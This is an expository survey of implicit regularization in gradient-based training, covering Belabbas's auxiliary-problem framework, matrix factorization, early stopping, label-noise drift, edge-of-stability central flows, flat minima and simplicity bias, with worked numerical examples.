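For models that multiply matrices, we generally have no mirror flow from which to derive a regularizer. If we guess a regularizer, such as the nuclear norm, we need another way to check it. Belabbas (2020), in *On implicit regularization*, proposes a test that generalizes the proofs for gradient descent and mirror descent. Those proofs use the facts that training never leaves a certain set and that any interpolating solution in that set solves the auxiliary problem.

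### The definition

Belabbas's training problem consists of a loss J(x), a rule dx/dt = f(x) for how the parameters move, and a start x(0). The rule is usually gradient flow, f = −∇J. The auxiliary problem is to

minimize K(x) subject to r1(x) = 0, …, rq(x) = 0,

where K is the regularizer. A point is *feasible* if it satisfies all the constraints, and every feasible point must be a minimum of the loss. The auxiliary problem has no method or start of its own, because only the location of its solution matters.

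The auxiliary problem *exactly* regularizes training if, for every dataset, training ends at a point that minimizes K among all feasible points. It *approximately* regularizes training if the endpoint comes close to minimizing K, though Belabbas doesn't specify how close.

The *pre-critical set* contains every x for which some multipliers λ1, …, λq satisfy the stationarity condition

∇K(x) + λ1·∇r1(x) + … + λq·∇rq(x) = 0,

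whether or not x fits the data. If the constraint gradients are linearly independent, a solution of the auxiliary problem must satisfy this condition as well as the constraints. We should therefore look for solutions where the pre-critical set crosses the feasible set.

The two problems are *compatible* if a training run that starts in the pre-critical set always stays in it. Strictly, Belabbas requires this only for the components of the set that contain minimizers of K, and only for a stated collection of datasets.

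In the running example, K = ½(x1² + x2²) and the constraint is x1 + 2·x2 − 5 = 0. The stationarity condition is x + λ(1, 2) = 0, so the pre-critical set is the line through the origin along (1, 2), which is the span of the data. Gradient flow from any point on this line stays on it and ends at the minimum-norm solution, (1, 2).

The set can also be curved. With the entropy potential as the regularizer, the condition is (log x1, log x2) + λ(1, 2) = 0, which gives the curve (q, q²). Mirror descent from (1, 1) stays on this curve even with finite steps. The natural gradient descent step to (1.2, 1.4) left the curve, because 1.2² is 1.44.

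### Compatible problems with the wrong endpoint

Compatibility does not guarantee that training ends at the auxiliary problem's solution, because the definition does not restrict where training starts. The run from (3, 0), which is not on the line, ends at a squared norm of 12.2 instead of 5.

In any least-squares problem, training does not change the part of the starting point that is perpendicular to the data (Josz, 2026, *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*). A run that starts outside the pre-critical set therefore never gets closer to it. Starting closer to the origin reduces the resulting error.

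Training can reach the wrong solution even when it starts inside the pre-critical set. In one of Belabbas's examples, the unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix X (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues), and the only measurement is tr(AX) = y. The model is X = UUᵀ, and training runs gradient flow on U. The regularizer is the trace of X, which for such matrices equals the nuclear norm. The stationarity condition is U = λAU, so the nonzero columns of U must be eigenvectors of A with the same eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of A are distinct, the pre-critical set has one branch for each eigenvector, and a run that starts on a branch stays on it.

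Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, let y = 2, and let U have a single column (u1, u2). The feasible set is the ellipse 2u1² + u2² = 2, the trace is u1² + u2², and the branches are the two coordinate axes. Apart from a constant factor in time, gradient flow is

du1/dt = −2(2u1² + u2² − 2)·u1

du2/dt = −(2u1² + u2² − 2)·u2.

A coordinate that starts at zero stays at zero. Runs on the horizontal axis therefore end at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), where the trace is 1, its minimum. Runs on the vertical axis end at (0, √2) or (0, −√2), which are stationary points of the auxiliary problem but have a trace of 2, the largest of any feasible point. The axes meet at the origin and form one connected set, so restricting the definition to components that contain minimizers excludes the vertical axis only if "component" means "branch".

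Starts off the axes show why a small initialization helps. Dividing the two equations shows that u1/u2² stays constant during training, which gives these endpoints:

| Start | Trace at the end |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.39 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.05 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 1.005 |
| (0.0001, 0.01) | 1.39 |

Near zero, u1 grows at twice the exponential rate of u2, so a smaller start gives u1 more time to pull ahead. The last start is smaller than the one above it, but it is so close to the vertical axis that the faster growth of u1 only makes up for how far behind u2 it began. Shrinking the start lets u1 pull ahead if the direction of the start stays fixed.

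### An auxiliary problem that always exists

Belabbas also considers the squared distance to a run's own endpoint x*, K(x) = ‖x − x*‖², and calls this the *trivial* regularization problem. Belabbas states that its pre-critical set is the single point x*. Training that starts at x* stays there, so the set is invariant and the two problems are compatible.

This construction works for any convergent run, so the mere existence of a compatible auxiliary problem is no evidence about how training selects solutions.

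Belabbas's remedy is a rule of thumb that a regularizer is more useful the larger the dimension of its pre-critical set. That dimension is zero for the trivial problem and q for the norm in least squares with q independent examples. Dimension matters because the correct outputs do not appear in the stationarity condition in least squares, so a single pre-critical set has to contain the endpoints for all possible outputs. The line along (1, 2) contains them all, since training from the origin ends at (y/5)·(1, 2) for any correct output y, whereas the single point (1, 2) is the right endpoint only for y = 5.

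But the dimension also depends on how we write the constraints. Belabbas gets a single point for the trivial problem only by leaving them out. If we include the constraint x1 + 2·x2 = 5, the stationarity condition becomes 2(x − x*) + λ(1, 2) = 0, whose solutions form a line through x*. When training starts from the origin, this is the same line as for the norm. We could also use the two constraints x − x* = 0, which the definition allows because x* is a minimum of the loss. Then every point in the plane satisfies the stationarity condition for some multipliers. So the dimension for the trivial problem can be zero, one or two, without the problem becoming any more informative.

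A constant regularizer causes a worse problem for this rule. If K = 0, every point satisfies the stationarity condition with all multipliers equal to zero, so the pre-critical set is the whole space. It has the largest possible dimension, and no run can leave it. Every feasible point minimizes K, so the auxiliary problem exactly regularizes any training that reaches a feasible point, but it doesn't favor any feasible point over another. Belabbas writes in the introduction that the solution should be "essentially unique", which would exclude this case, but the formal definition does not require this.

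Requiring the regularizer to be independent of the data would exclude the trivial problem but not the constant one. But Belabbas's definitions allow both K and the constraints to depend on the data. *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (2022) argues that in neural networks the selection generally depends on the data.

### Five steps from compatibility to selection

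Belabbas recognizes that compatibility is not enough and makes it the first step of a longer "blueprint":

1. Find a collection of datasets for which the training problem and the auxiliary problem are compatible.
2. Check that runs that start in the pre-critical set converge to a feasible point.
3. Check that this point minimizes K and is not merely stationary.
4. If the start does not depend on the data, check that training approaches the pre-critical set from there.
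5. Check that for datasets outside the collection, training still ends near a minimizer of K.

Step 3 excludes the vertical axis in the matrix example. A model with two parameters shows why we also need steps 2 and 4. Let the model's output be w1·w2 and the correct output be 1, with loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)² and regularizer ½(w1² + w2²). The stationarity conditions are w1 + λw2 = 0 and w2 + λw1 = 0, so the pre-critical set consists of the diagonals w1 = w2 and w1 = −w2. Gradient flow that starts on either diagonal stays on it.

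A run from (1, −1) moves along the diagonal w1 = −w2 and converges to (0, 0), where the output is 0 and the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in the direction (1, 1), but a run on the diagonal never moves in that direction. So the two problems are compatible on this diagonal, but the run never fits the data, and Step 2 rules out such cases.

If training instead starts at (2, 0), off both diagonals, gradient flow keeps w1² − w2² at its initial value of 4 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The squared norm there is 4.47, whereas the minimum is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Step 4 fails here because training doesn't converge to the diagonal that contains the minimizers.

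A different optimizer can fix this. Josz studies *normalized gradient descent*, in which each step has a length α chosen in advance, however small the gradient is. In this example, one step multiplies w1² − w2² by

1 − α²/(w1² + w2²).

With ordinary gradient descent the shrinking stops near a minimum, but with normalized steps it can continue. Josz proves that if the step lengths start small enough and decrease slowly enough, for example like k^(−1/4) at step k, the run almost surely converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The proof requires the sum of the squared step lengths to be infinite.

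### An equation for finding the regularizer

The blueprint tests a regularizer that we already have in mind. Belabbas also suggests a way to find one, by solving a differential equation for K:

∇²K·f + λ1·∇²r1·f + … + λq·∇²rq·f = 0.

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives. Belabbas says that this equation follows from the invariance of the pre-critical set but omits the derivation. When we carry it out, we get an additional term. If a run stays in the pre-critical set, the stationarity condition holds at every moment, with multipliers that can change over time. Differentiating it with respect to time gives

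∇²K·f + Σ λi·∇²ri·f + Σ (dλi/dt)·∇ri = 0.

Belabbas's equation omits the last sum, which is generally not zero. In the running example, ∇²K is the identity matrix, and the constraint is linear, so its second derivatives are zero. The published equation then reduces to f = 0, which would mean that training never changes the parameters. The corrected equation becomes f + (dλ/dt)·(1, 2) = 0, which holds because f is minus the current error times (1, 2) and dλ/dt equals the error.

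A second difficulty is that Belabbas applies the equation with constraints that require each example's *loss*, rather than its error, to be zero. The gradient of a squared error is zero at a perfect fit, so at any feasible point the stationarity condition reduces to ∇K = 0. If we write the constraint in the running example as ½(x1 + 2·x2 − 5)² = 0, the pre-critical set is the line along (1, 2) without the point (1, 2), which is the solution we want.

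Belabbas uses the equation to propose two regularizers for linear models whose loss on an example with input c and correct output y is some function of c·x − y. One is ‖x‖². This is correct when training starts at zero, but the least-squares proof already shows it without the equation. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) extends the argument to models that apply a strictly monotonic function to c·x. The paper proves that if gradient flow converges to zero loss, it ends at the perfect fit closest to the start. The proof inverts the monotonic function, which makes the constraints linear again.

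Belabbas's other proposed regularizer is the sum of (ci·x)² over the examples. At every perfect fit, ci·x equals the correct output yi, so this regularizer has the same value at all of them, which is 25 in the running example. Like the constant regularizer, it solves the published equation but doesn't favor any perfect fit over another.

The corrected equation explains the results on mirror descent. For linear constraints, it requires ∇²K·f to be a weighted sum of the inputs. Mirror flow satisfies this with K = ψ, because ∇ψ(x) changes at the rate −∇L, which is such a sum for a linear model. Recent work on optimizers also uses mirror flows to find regularizers. For example, *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) writes a smoothed form of sign descent as a mirror flow, constructs its potential, and checks the conditions under which the flow converges. An existing theorem then identifies the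 selected solution.

### The application to matrix factorization

Belabbas developed this framework to study a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and others. Given q measurements tr(AiX) = yi of a positive semidefinite matrix X = UUᵀ, they conjectured that gradient flow on U from a start near zero ends near the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit all the measurements. They proved versions of this for a single measurement and for commuting matrices Ai. In the commuting case the training problem and the auxiliary problem are compatible, but Belabbas points out that a small change to one matrix can send training far from the pre-critical set. Belabbas therefore needed a more robust collection of datasets for step 5.

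The argument starts with the behavior near zero, where the products tr(AiX) are negligible compared with the yi. There gradient flow is approximately

dU/dt = BU, with B = y1·A1 + … + yq·Aq.

Each component of U along an eigenvector of B grows exponentially at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue. The component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates, so U passes close to a matrix of rank one. Belabbas proves this for almost all data and initializations, provided the initialization is small enough.

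Training need not *end* at a matrix of rank one. Suppose that A1 measures the first diagonal entry of a 2×2 matrix and A2 the second, with y1 = 2 and y2 = 1, and that X starts at 10⁻⁶ times the identity. When the first entry reaches 1, the second is only about 0.0014, so X is nearly of rank one. But then the second entry grows too, and training ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.

To control the rest of the path, Belabbas introduces the *tame spectrum* condition. The sum A1 + … + Aq must have a single largest eigenvalue, and all its other nonzero eigenvalues must be equal. The ranks of the Ai must also add up to the rank of their sum. Under these conditions, Belabbas proves that the problems are compatible for X of rank one. After a change of coordinates, the relevant branch of the pre-critical set is a q-dimensional subspace that crosses the set of minima at 2^q points. Only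 two of these points, u and −u, solve the auxiliary problem, and both give the same matrix X = uuᵀ. The direction that dominates near zero lies in the subspace, and its coordinates there have the same signs as those of one of these two points.

A small example shows how the start picks out the right point. Let A1 = b1b1ᵀ and A2 = b2b2ᵀ with b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (0.6, 0.8), and let both measurements equal 1. If X = uuᵀ, then b1·u and b2·u must each be 1 or −1, which leaves four possibilities:

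| u | Trace of X |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) or (−1, −0.5) | 1.25 |
| (1, −2) or (−1, 2) | 5 |

These are the smallest and largest traces among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the measurements, including those of rank two. The matrix B has eigenvalue 1.6 along (2, 1) and 0.4 along (1, −2), so X grows faster near zero in the direction of (1, 0.5). Training ends with a trace of about 1.275 if X starts at 0.01 times the identity, and 1.251 if it starts at 0.0001 times the identity. The theorem for commuting matrices does not cover this example, because A1 and A2 do not commute.

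Compatibility does not help select a solution here, however. Since b1 and b2 span the plane, every u that is perpendicular to neither of them satisfies the stationarity condition for some multipliers. The pre-critical set is therefore almost the whole plane, and the small initialization alone determines which solution training selects. The tame condition usefully restricts the pre-critical set only when some of the Ai have rank greater than one.

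### How much of the conjecture the paper proves

Belabbas's abstract claims to "settle the conjecture", but the text calls the conjecture only "mostly true" and says that it fails in its strictest form. The proofs are also incomplete, even under the tame spectrum condition. For rank-one starts, the paper works out the last step, convergence to the smallest nuclear norm, only for two measurements, and says that a similar approach works for more. For full-rank starts, which the conjecture allows, it argues informally that training stays near the rank-one matrices if the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the others. The firmest results are compatibility for rank-one matrices and convergence to a stationary point from almost every start in the invariant subspace.

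Belabbas then simulated training away from the ideal conditions and measured a relative error, which is 0 if training ends at the smallest feasible nuclear norm and 1 if it ends at the largest. With 10,000 random triples of 7×7 measurement matrices and starts of scale 10⁻¹⁰, the average error fell rapidly as the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the others grew, and the endpoints came closer to rank one.

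A second experiment used pairs of 4×4 matrices and made the smaller eigenvalues unequal, which violates the tame condition. This affected the error much less than changing the gap did. In a third experiment, Belabbas shrank the initialization for two sets of eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 2, the error appeared to vanish as the initialization shrank. With 1, 1, 2 and 2, the error was lowest at a positive initialization scale and did not vanish.

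The failing case has no gap between its two largest eigenvalues, so these experiments suggest that the gap matters more than the exact tame condition. This is encouraging for step 5, because real data would almost never have exactly equal eigenvalues. But the experiments used randomly drawn matrices, and Belabbas notes that one can construct data for which the conjecture fails even approximately. Razin and Cohen, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, prove that norms do not explain which solution training selects in some natural matrix problems.

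### Later work

Belabbas's definition does not seem to have become standard. In 2022, *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* still listed the mathematical definition of implicit regularization among the basic theoretical questions, and in 2026 Josz wrote that no formal definition exists.

Invariant sets, which gradient flow cannot leave, have also proved useful without an auxiliary problem. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) use them to explain training. Unlike Belabbas, who derives such sets from a chosen regularizer, they derive theirs from the rank of the factors and the pattern of known matrix entries, so they don't have to assume that training minimizes any particular function. In their experiments, the pattern of known entries determined whether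 training found the smallest nuclear norm, the lowest rank or neither.

Belabbas had promised a fuller treatment of the equation for K, but *On gradient flows initialized near maxima* (Belabbas, 2021), published the following year, takes a different approach to selection. It considers typical smooth functions on a closed space such as a sphere. From a random start close to a given maximum, gradient flow reaches one of at most two minima with high probability, however many minima the function has. As with the rank-one matrices, this happens because the fastest-growing direction dominates as the flow leaves the maximum. The flow can follow that direction either way, and tracing the two paths to their ends identifies the minima without any regularizer.

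## The view that training shapes the path rather than the endpoint

An auxiliary problem describes where training ends. But many runs stop before they reach a minimum, and some influences on a run fade before then. Other researchers therefore look for the regularizer in the dynamics at each moment. In their view, the parameters move as if the loss contained an extra term. This term can depend on the time, the step size or the noise, and it may disappear by the end of the run.

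### Early stopping as a fading ridge penalty

Consider a single direction in which the loss is ½s(x − x*)², where s is the curvature and x* is the minimum. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to x* by 1 − ηs, so t steps from zero reach

x(t) = (1 − (1 − ηs)^t)·x*.

With a ridge penalty ½λx², the minimum moves to x*·s/(s + λ). The two points coincide when

λ = s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1).

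So stopping after t steps has exactly the same effect as training to the end with a ridge penalty of this strength. For s = 1 and η = 0.1, the equivalent penalty is about 0.54 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. In the running example x1 + 2·x2 = 5, the curvature along (1, 2) is 5, so with η = 0.1 the equivalent penalty is 5/(2^t − 1). After one step the penalty is 5, and ridge regression with λ = 5 gives (0.5, 1), the same as the first iterate.

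When the directions have different curvatures, no single λ matches all of them. After 10 steps with η = 0.1, a direction with s = 0.1 has an equivalent penalty of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for s = 1. Early stopping penalizes flat directions more because training has made less progress along them. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, collect all the directions into one matrix. Let AᵀA = VSVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds the curvatures and the columns of V are the corresponding directions. If training starts at zero and η is less than 1 divided by the largest curvature, then x(t) minimizes

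½‖Ax − b‖² + ½xᵀQx, with Q = V·S·((I − ηS)^(−t) − I)^(−1)·Vᵀ.

For a direction with zero curvature, the formula takes its limiting value, 1/(ηt). The matrix Q depends on the inputs A but not on the correct outputs b, so the regularizer depends on the data, but we can write it down before seeing b.

Ordinary ridge regression is still a good guide to how well the stopped run predicts. Ali and colleagues assume that the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and compare gradient flow stopped at time T with ridge regression at λ = 1/T. For any inputs and any T, gradient flow's expected squared error in the parameters is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. If both methods use their best settings and the true parameters have no preferred direction, gradient flow's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

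Their formula for the error also explains when stopping early helps. With the loss averaged over n examples, a direction of curvature s contributes

β²·e^(−2sT) + (σ²/n)·(1 − e^(−sT))²/s,

where β is the true parameter in that direction and σ² is the variance of the noise. The part that comes from β shrinks as training learns the signal, and the part that comes from σ² grows as training fits the noise. For s = 0.01, the noise part eventually reaches 100·σ²/n, but at T = 10 it is only about 0.9·σ²/n. By then training has also learned less than a tenth of the signal in that direction. Stopping there is a good trade if the flat directions contain mostly noise and a bad one if they contain much of the signal.

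### Finite steps and the squared gradient

A run that continues to a minimum can still take a different path from gradient flow, because its steps are finite. *Backward error analysis*, a technique from numerical analysis, looks for a slightly different flow that passes through the points gradient descent actually visits. Suppose the new flow is

dx/dt = −∇L(x) + η·f1(x),

with f1 still unknown. Let H be the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Over a time η, a Taylor expansion shows that this flow moves the parameters by

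−η∇L + η²·(f1 + ½H∇L),

up to terms of order η³. Gradient descent moves them by −η∇L, so the bracket has to vanish and f1 = −½H∇L. This equals −¼ times the gradient of ‖∇L‖². So gradient descent approximately follows the gradient flow of the modified loss

L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this result in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* and gave the extra term the same name. With that term included, the gap between a single step and the flow falls from order η² to order η³.

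We can check this on the quadratic ½sx² with ηs = 0.1. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9. The plain flow multiplies it by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.9048, and the modified flow by e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.9003.

The squared gradient is zero at every minimum, so it can't rank the minima. As the regularizer of an auxiliary problem it would be as uninformative as a constant. It can still affect where training ends, by steering the path. Take the model with output w1·w2 and loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)², for which

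‖∇L‖² = 2(w1² + w2²)·L.

As long as the loss is positive, the penalty favors small weights. From (2, 0), gradient flow ends at a squared norm of 4.47, while gradient descent ends at 4.42 with a step size of 0.1 and at 3.65 with a step size of 0.4. The approximation is crude at 0.4, but the shift is in the predicted direction. Barrett and Dherin also point out that the penalty doesn't help training escape a local minimum, because the local minima of the original loss are also local minima of the modified one.

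In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger step sizes went with smaller gradients relative to the loss, flatter minima and better test accuracy. Since the step size affects many things at once, they also added the squared-gradient penalty explicitly, and test accuracy rose. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to mini-batches and also reports higher test accuracy from the implicit regularizer. Rudoler and colleagues instead estimate such penalties, including the early-stopping one, from training runs.

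### Label noise moves the parameters along the set of minima

Unlike the squared gradient, noise can steer training toward some minima over others. Suppose that at every step the trainer adds a fresh random error, with mean zero and variance σ², to the correct output of the current example. The gradient is then no longer zero at an interpolating solution, so the parameters keep jittering around the set of minima.

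The jitter has no average direction of its own, but it produces a steady drift. For squared loss, a direction with more curvature receives more noise, and the loss also pulls the parameters back more strongly in that direction. The two effects nearly cancel, so for small η the jitter has a variance of about ησ²/2 in every direction that leads off the set of minima. A parameter at distance x from the set, in a direction with curvature s, feels an extra gradient of ½x²·∇s. This has the same sign on both sides of the set, so it doesn't average out. Summed over directions, it moves the parameters by about

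−(η²σ²/4)·∇tr(H)

per step, along the set of minima. Here tr(H), the *trace* of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures. The loss is constant along the set, so nothing pushes back, and the tiny movements accumulate.

The model with output w1·w2 shows how slow this is. At a minimum the trace is w1² + w2², which is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). As in the product model that Aladrah and colleagues studied, each step multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − η²e², where e is the current error. With label noise, the average of e² never falls below σ², so w1² − w2² keeps shrinking. For η = σ = 0.1, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 roughly every 10,000 steps, and halving η makes this take about four times as long. A run that first reached (2.06, 0.49) would eventually settle around (1, 1).

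Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved the first general theorem of this kind. Among parameter settings with zero training error, training with label noise is attracted to exactly those that locally minimize

the average over the examples of ‖∇f(xi)‖²,

where f(xi) is the model's output on example i and the gradient is with respect to the parameters. At an interpolating solution this is the trace of the Hessian, up to a constant factor.

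One of their experiments recovers a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements, using the model X = UUᵀ. For such measurements, the expected value of the regularizer is a multiple of the nuclear norm of X. They started training from the identity matrix, which is far from the near-zero initializations that tend to make rank grow step by step. The training error quickly went to zero with or without label noise. The test error stayed large without noise, but with noise it also went to zero, though much more slowly.

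Blanc and colleagues could follow the drift for only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the trace changes by an amount that vanishes as η goes to zero. In 2021, Damian and others joined many such stretches to show that training reaches an approximate stationary point of the loss plus the regularizer. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), Li, Wang and Arora described the whole path over η^(−2) steps in the limit of small η, for general noise as well as label noise. They tracked the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current point, which removes the fast jitter and leaves only the slow drift.

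For the diagonal model xi = ui² − vi², they show that the regularizer becomes a weighted ℓ1 norm whose weights depend on the inputs. On x1 + 2·x2 = 5, it is proportional to |x1| + 4·|x2|. The weight on |x2| is 4 because the gradient with respect to u2 and v2 contains the second input, 2, and the regularizer squares it. The lowest value on the line is 5, at (5, 0), while (0, 2.5) gives 10. So label noise favors (5, 0), whereas a tiny initialization without noise leads to (0, 2.5). Both solutions are sparse but use different inputs.

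Blanc and colleagues conjecture that hard-to-fit data could keep ordinary mini-batch noise from dying out, since training with label noise is like training on contradictory copies of each example. The drift also occurs only if the curvature varies along the set of minima. In a linear model trained directly on its weights, the Hessian is constant, so label noise doesn't favor any minimum over the others.

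### Training at the edge of stability

Large steps have a stronger effect than backward error analysis predicts. On the quadratic ½sx², gradient descent with step size η diverges if s exceeds 2/η. With ηs = 2.1, each step multiplies x by −1.1, while the modified flow would multiply it by about 0.01 and converge.

The largest curvature at a point is called the *sharpness*. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that a neural network's sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. It then hovers there while the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run. One would instead expect gradient descent either to stay where the sharpness is below 2/η or to diverge. If the step size drops during training, the sharpness immediately starts to rise again and stops at the new, higher threshold.

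The explanation needs one more term of the Taylor expansion than optimization theory usually keeps. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a center w along the sharpest direction u, at distance x. With S for the sharpness at w, the gradient is

∇L(w + x·u) ≈ ∇L(w) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S(w).

The term x·S·u drives the oscillation and changes sign with x, so it cancels over time. The term ½x²·∇S(w) doesn't change sign, so every step pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness. When the sharpness rises above 2/η, the oscillation grows until this push brings the sharpness back down, and then the oscillation dies away.

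Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the oscillation to get a smooth path, the *central flow*:

dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S).

Here σ² is the average of x², not the variance of any added noise. To find it, they require that the sharpness stay at 2/η, which gives

σ² = −2·(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

If following the loss gradient would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several curvatures reach the threshold together, a matrix replaces σ². The derivation assumes that the sharpness hovers at 2/η, as observed in experiments, and doesn't explain why the sharpness of neural networks rises to that level.

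Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six small architectures, including a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a Mamba sequence model. They trained the image models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the sequence models on a sorting task. In one run of the vision transformer with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900. From then on, gradient descent moved steadily away from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow, which also predicted the size of the oscillations. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports an approximate match on three other networks.

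The match gets worse with very large steps, with cross-entropy loss and with non-smooth components such as ReLU units. The theory covers only full-batch training, and computing the flow takes too much computation for large networks. Still, few theories of implicit regularization make numerical predictions about the path of a real network, and these predictions were mostly right.

The same experiments are evidence against using the squared-gradient penalty to explain what large steps do. Cohen and colleagues found that adding the penalty to gradient flow made it a slightly better approximation of gradient descent while the sharpness was below 2/η. But gradient flow was already accurate there, and most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose at the edge of stability, where the modified flow fails.

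The central flow amounts to gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This cap need not lead training to the flattest minimum. In the running example the sharpness is 5 everywhere, so the cap has no effect for any step size below 0.4. Training can also end well below the cap. In the w1·w2 model, gradient descent from (2, 0) with η = 0.5 ends at a sharpness of 2.61, while the cap is 4. Neural networks usually end just below the cap. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves the same way and proves why it does so for a large region of starting points.

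Several papers from 2026 strengthen the theoretical basis for the central flow or extend it. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, considers a loss made of a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε along it. As ε goes to zero, the motion separates into oscillations at every step, cycles of rising and falling sharpness over about 1/√ε steps, and a drift along the valley over about 1/ε steps. This drift is the central flow. The derivation matches powers of ε without bounding the error. It also assumes that the limiting path stays below the threshold, an assumption that fails in some artificial examples.

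*Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, so it reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first crosses 2/η, which the central flow leaves out. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay). In the paper's experiments, these flows tracked the optimizers through the transition to the edge of stability.

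### The dispute over flat minima

Label noise and large steps both steer training away from high curvature. Many researchers think this is why large steps and small batches often improve performance on new data. Barrett and Dherin cite the observation that flatter minima tend to have higher test accuracy.

The main objection is that curvature depends on the parameters, while test error depends only on the function they compute. In the w1·w2 model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100. Similarly, multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the network's curvature but not its predictions. Dinh and others made this argument in 2017. A sharp minimum can therefore generalize exactly as well as a flat one, so low curvature at the final parameters can't by itself be the cause of good generalization.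 Equal curvature doesn't imply equal predictions either, since all the solutions of x1 + 2·x2 = 5 are equally flat.

One reply is that training favors some equivalent parameter settings over others. If noise always moves the parameters toward the flattest setting that represents a given function, then we should compare functions by the lowest curvature each can have, which rescaling doesn't change. In the diagonal model, this lowest curvature is the weighted ℓ1 norm, which depends only on the weights xi and the inputs. Li and colleagues proved that this preference can greatly reduce the data needed. If only κ of d true weights are nonzero, training with label noise recovers them from a number of random examples proportional to κ·ln d, even from a large initialization, while gradient descent without noise needs a number proportional to d from such a start. With κ = 10 and d = 10,000, κ·ln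 d is about 92.

I find this reply convincing for the diagonal model, but low curvature helps there only because this parametrization links it to sparsity. If the true weights were not sparse, the same drift could make predictions worse.

For real networks, the evidence is less direct. When a larger step size gives both a flatter minimum and a lower test error, either could be a side effect of something else the step size changed. Barrett and Dherin's explicit penalty is a better test because it leaves the step size unchanged, but it alters the whole path, so the gain in accuracy may not come from the flatness of the endpoint. Cohen and colleagues set generalization aside, partly because the best test results usually also require small batches, which the central flow does not cover.

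## The view that the architecture does most of the selecting

Some researchers think the training method matters much less in selecting a solution than explanations based on regularizers or modified losses suggest. They think almost any method that fits the data would generalize about as well, because the *architecture*, the arrangement of a network's layers and units, already favors simple functions. This view fits the early experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which two very different optimizers gave almost the same test error.

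### From parameters to functions

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that this map is the main reason neural networks generalize. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Suppose a model outputs w1·w2, and each weight can be −1, 0 or 1. Five of the nine settings give the output 0, two give 1 and two give −1, so choosing parameters uniformly at random does not choose functions uniformly. Larger networks have much more of this redundancy. For example, if the weight out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights into that unit can take any values without changing the function.

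To measure the effect, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small ReLU network with 7 binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would appear twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), or about 1.1% for the most common one. If this pattern holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample can show only about ten of these.

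The common functions were simple ones. The ideal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the function, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it with Lempel-Ziv compression, applied to the list of the function's 128 outputs. A list with repeating patterns compresses well and counts as simple. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

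P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. This is only a ceiling: it rules out common complex functions, but not rare simple ones. The theory also doesn't prove that a given map favors any functions over others, so the evidence for *simplicity bias* in neural networks comes from the samples. Every high-probability function in the sample had low complexity, and other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results.

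### How strong the bias must be

Simple functions need a large advantage because there are so few of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random parameters are about equally likely to give a function of any given complexity. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), functions with K = 120 are collectively about a million times as likely as those with K = 20.

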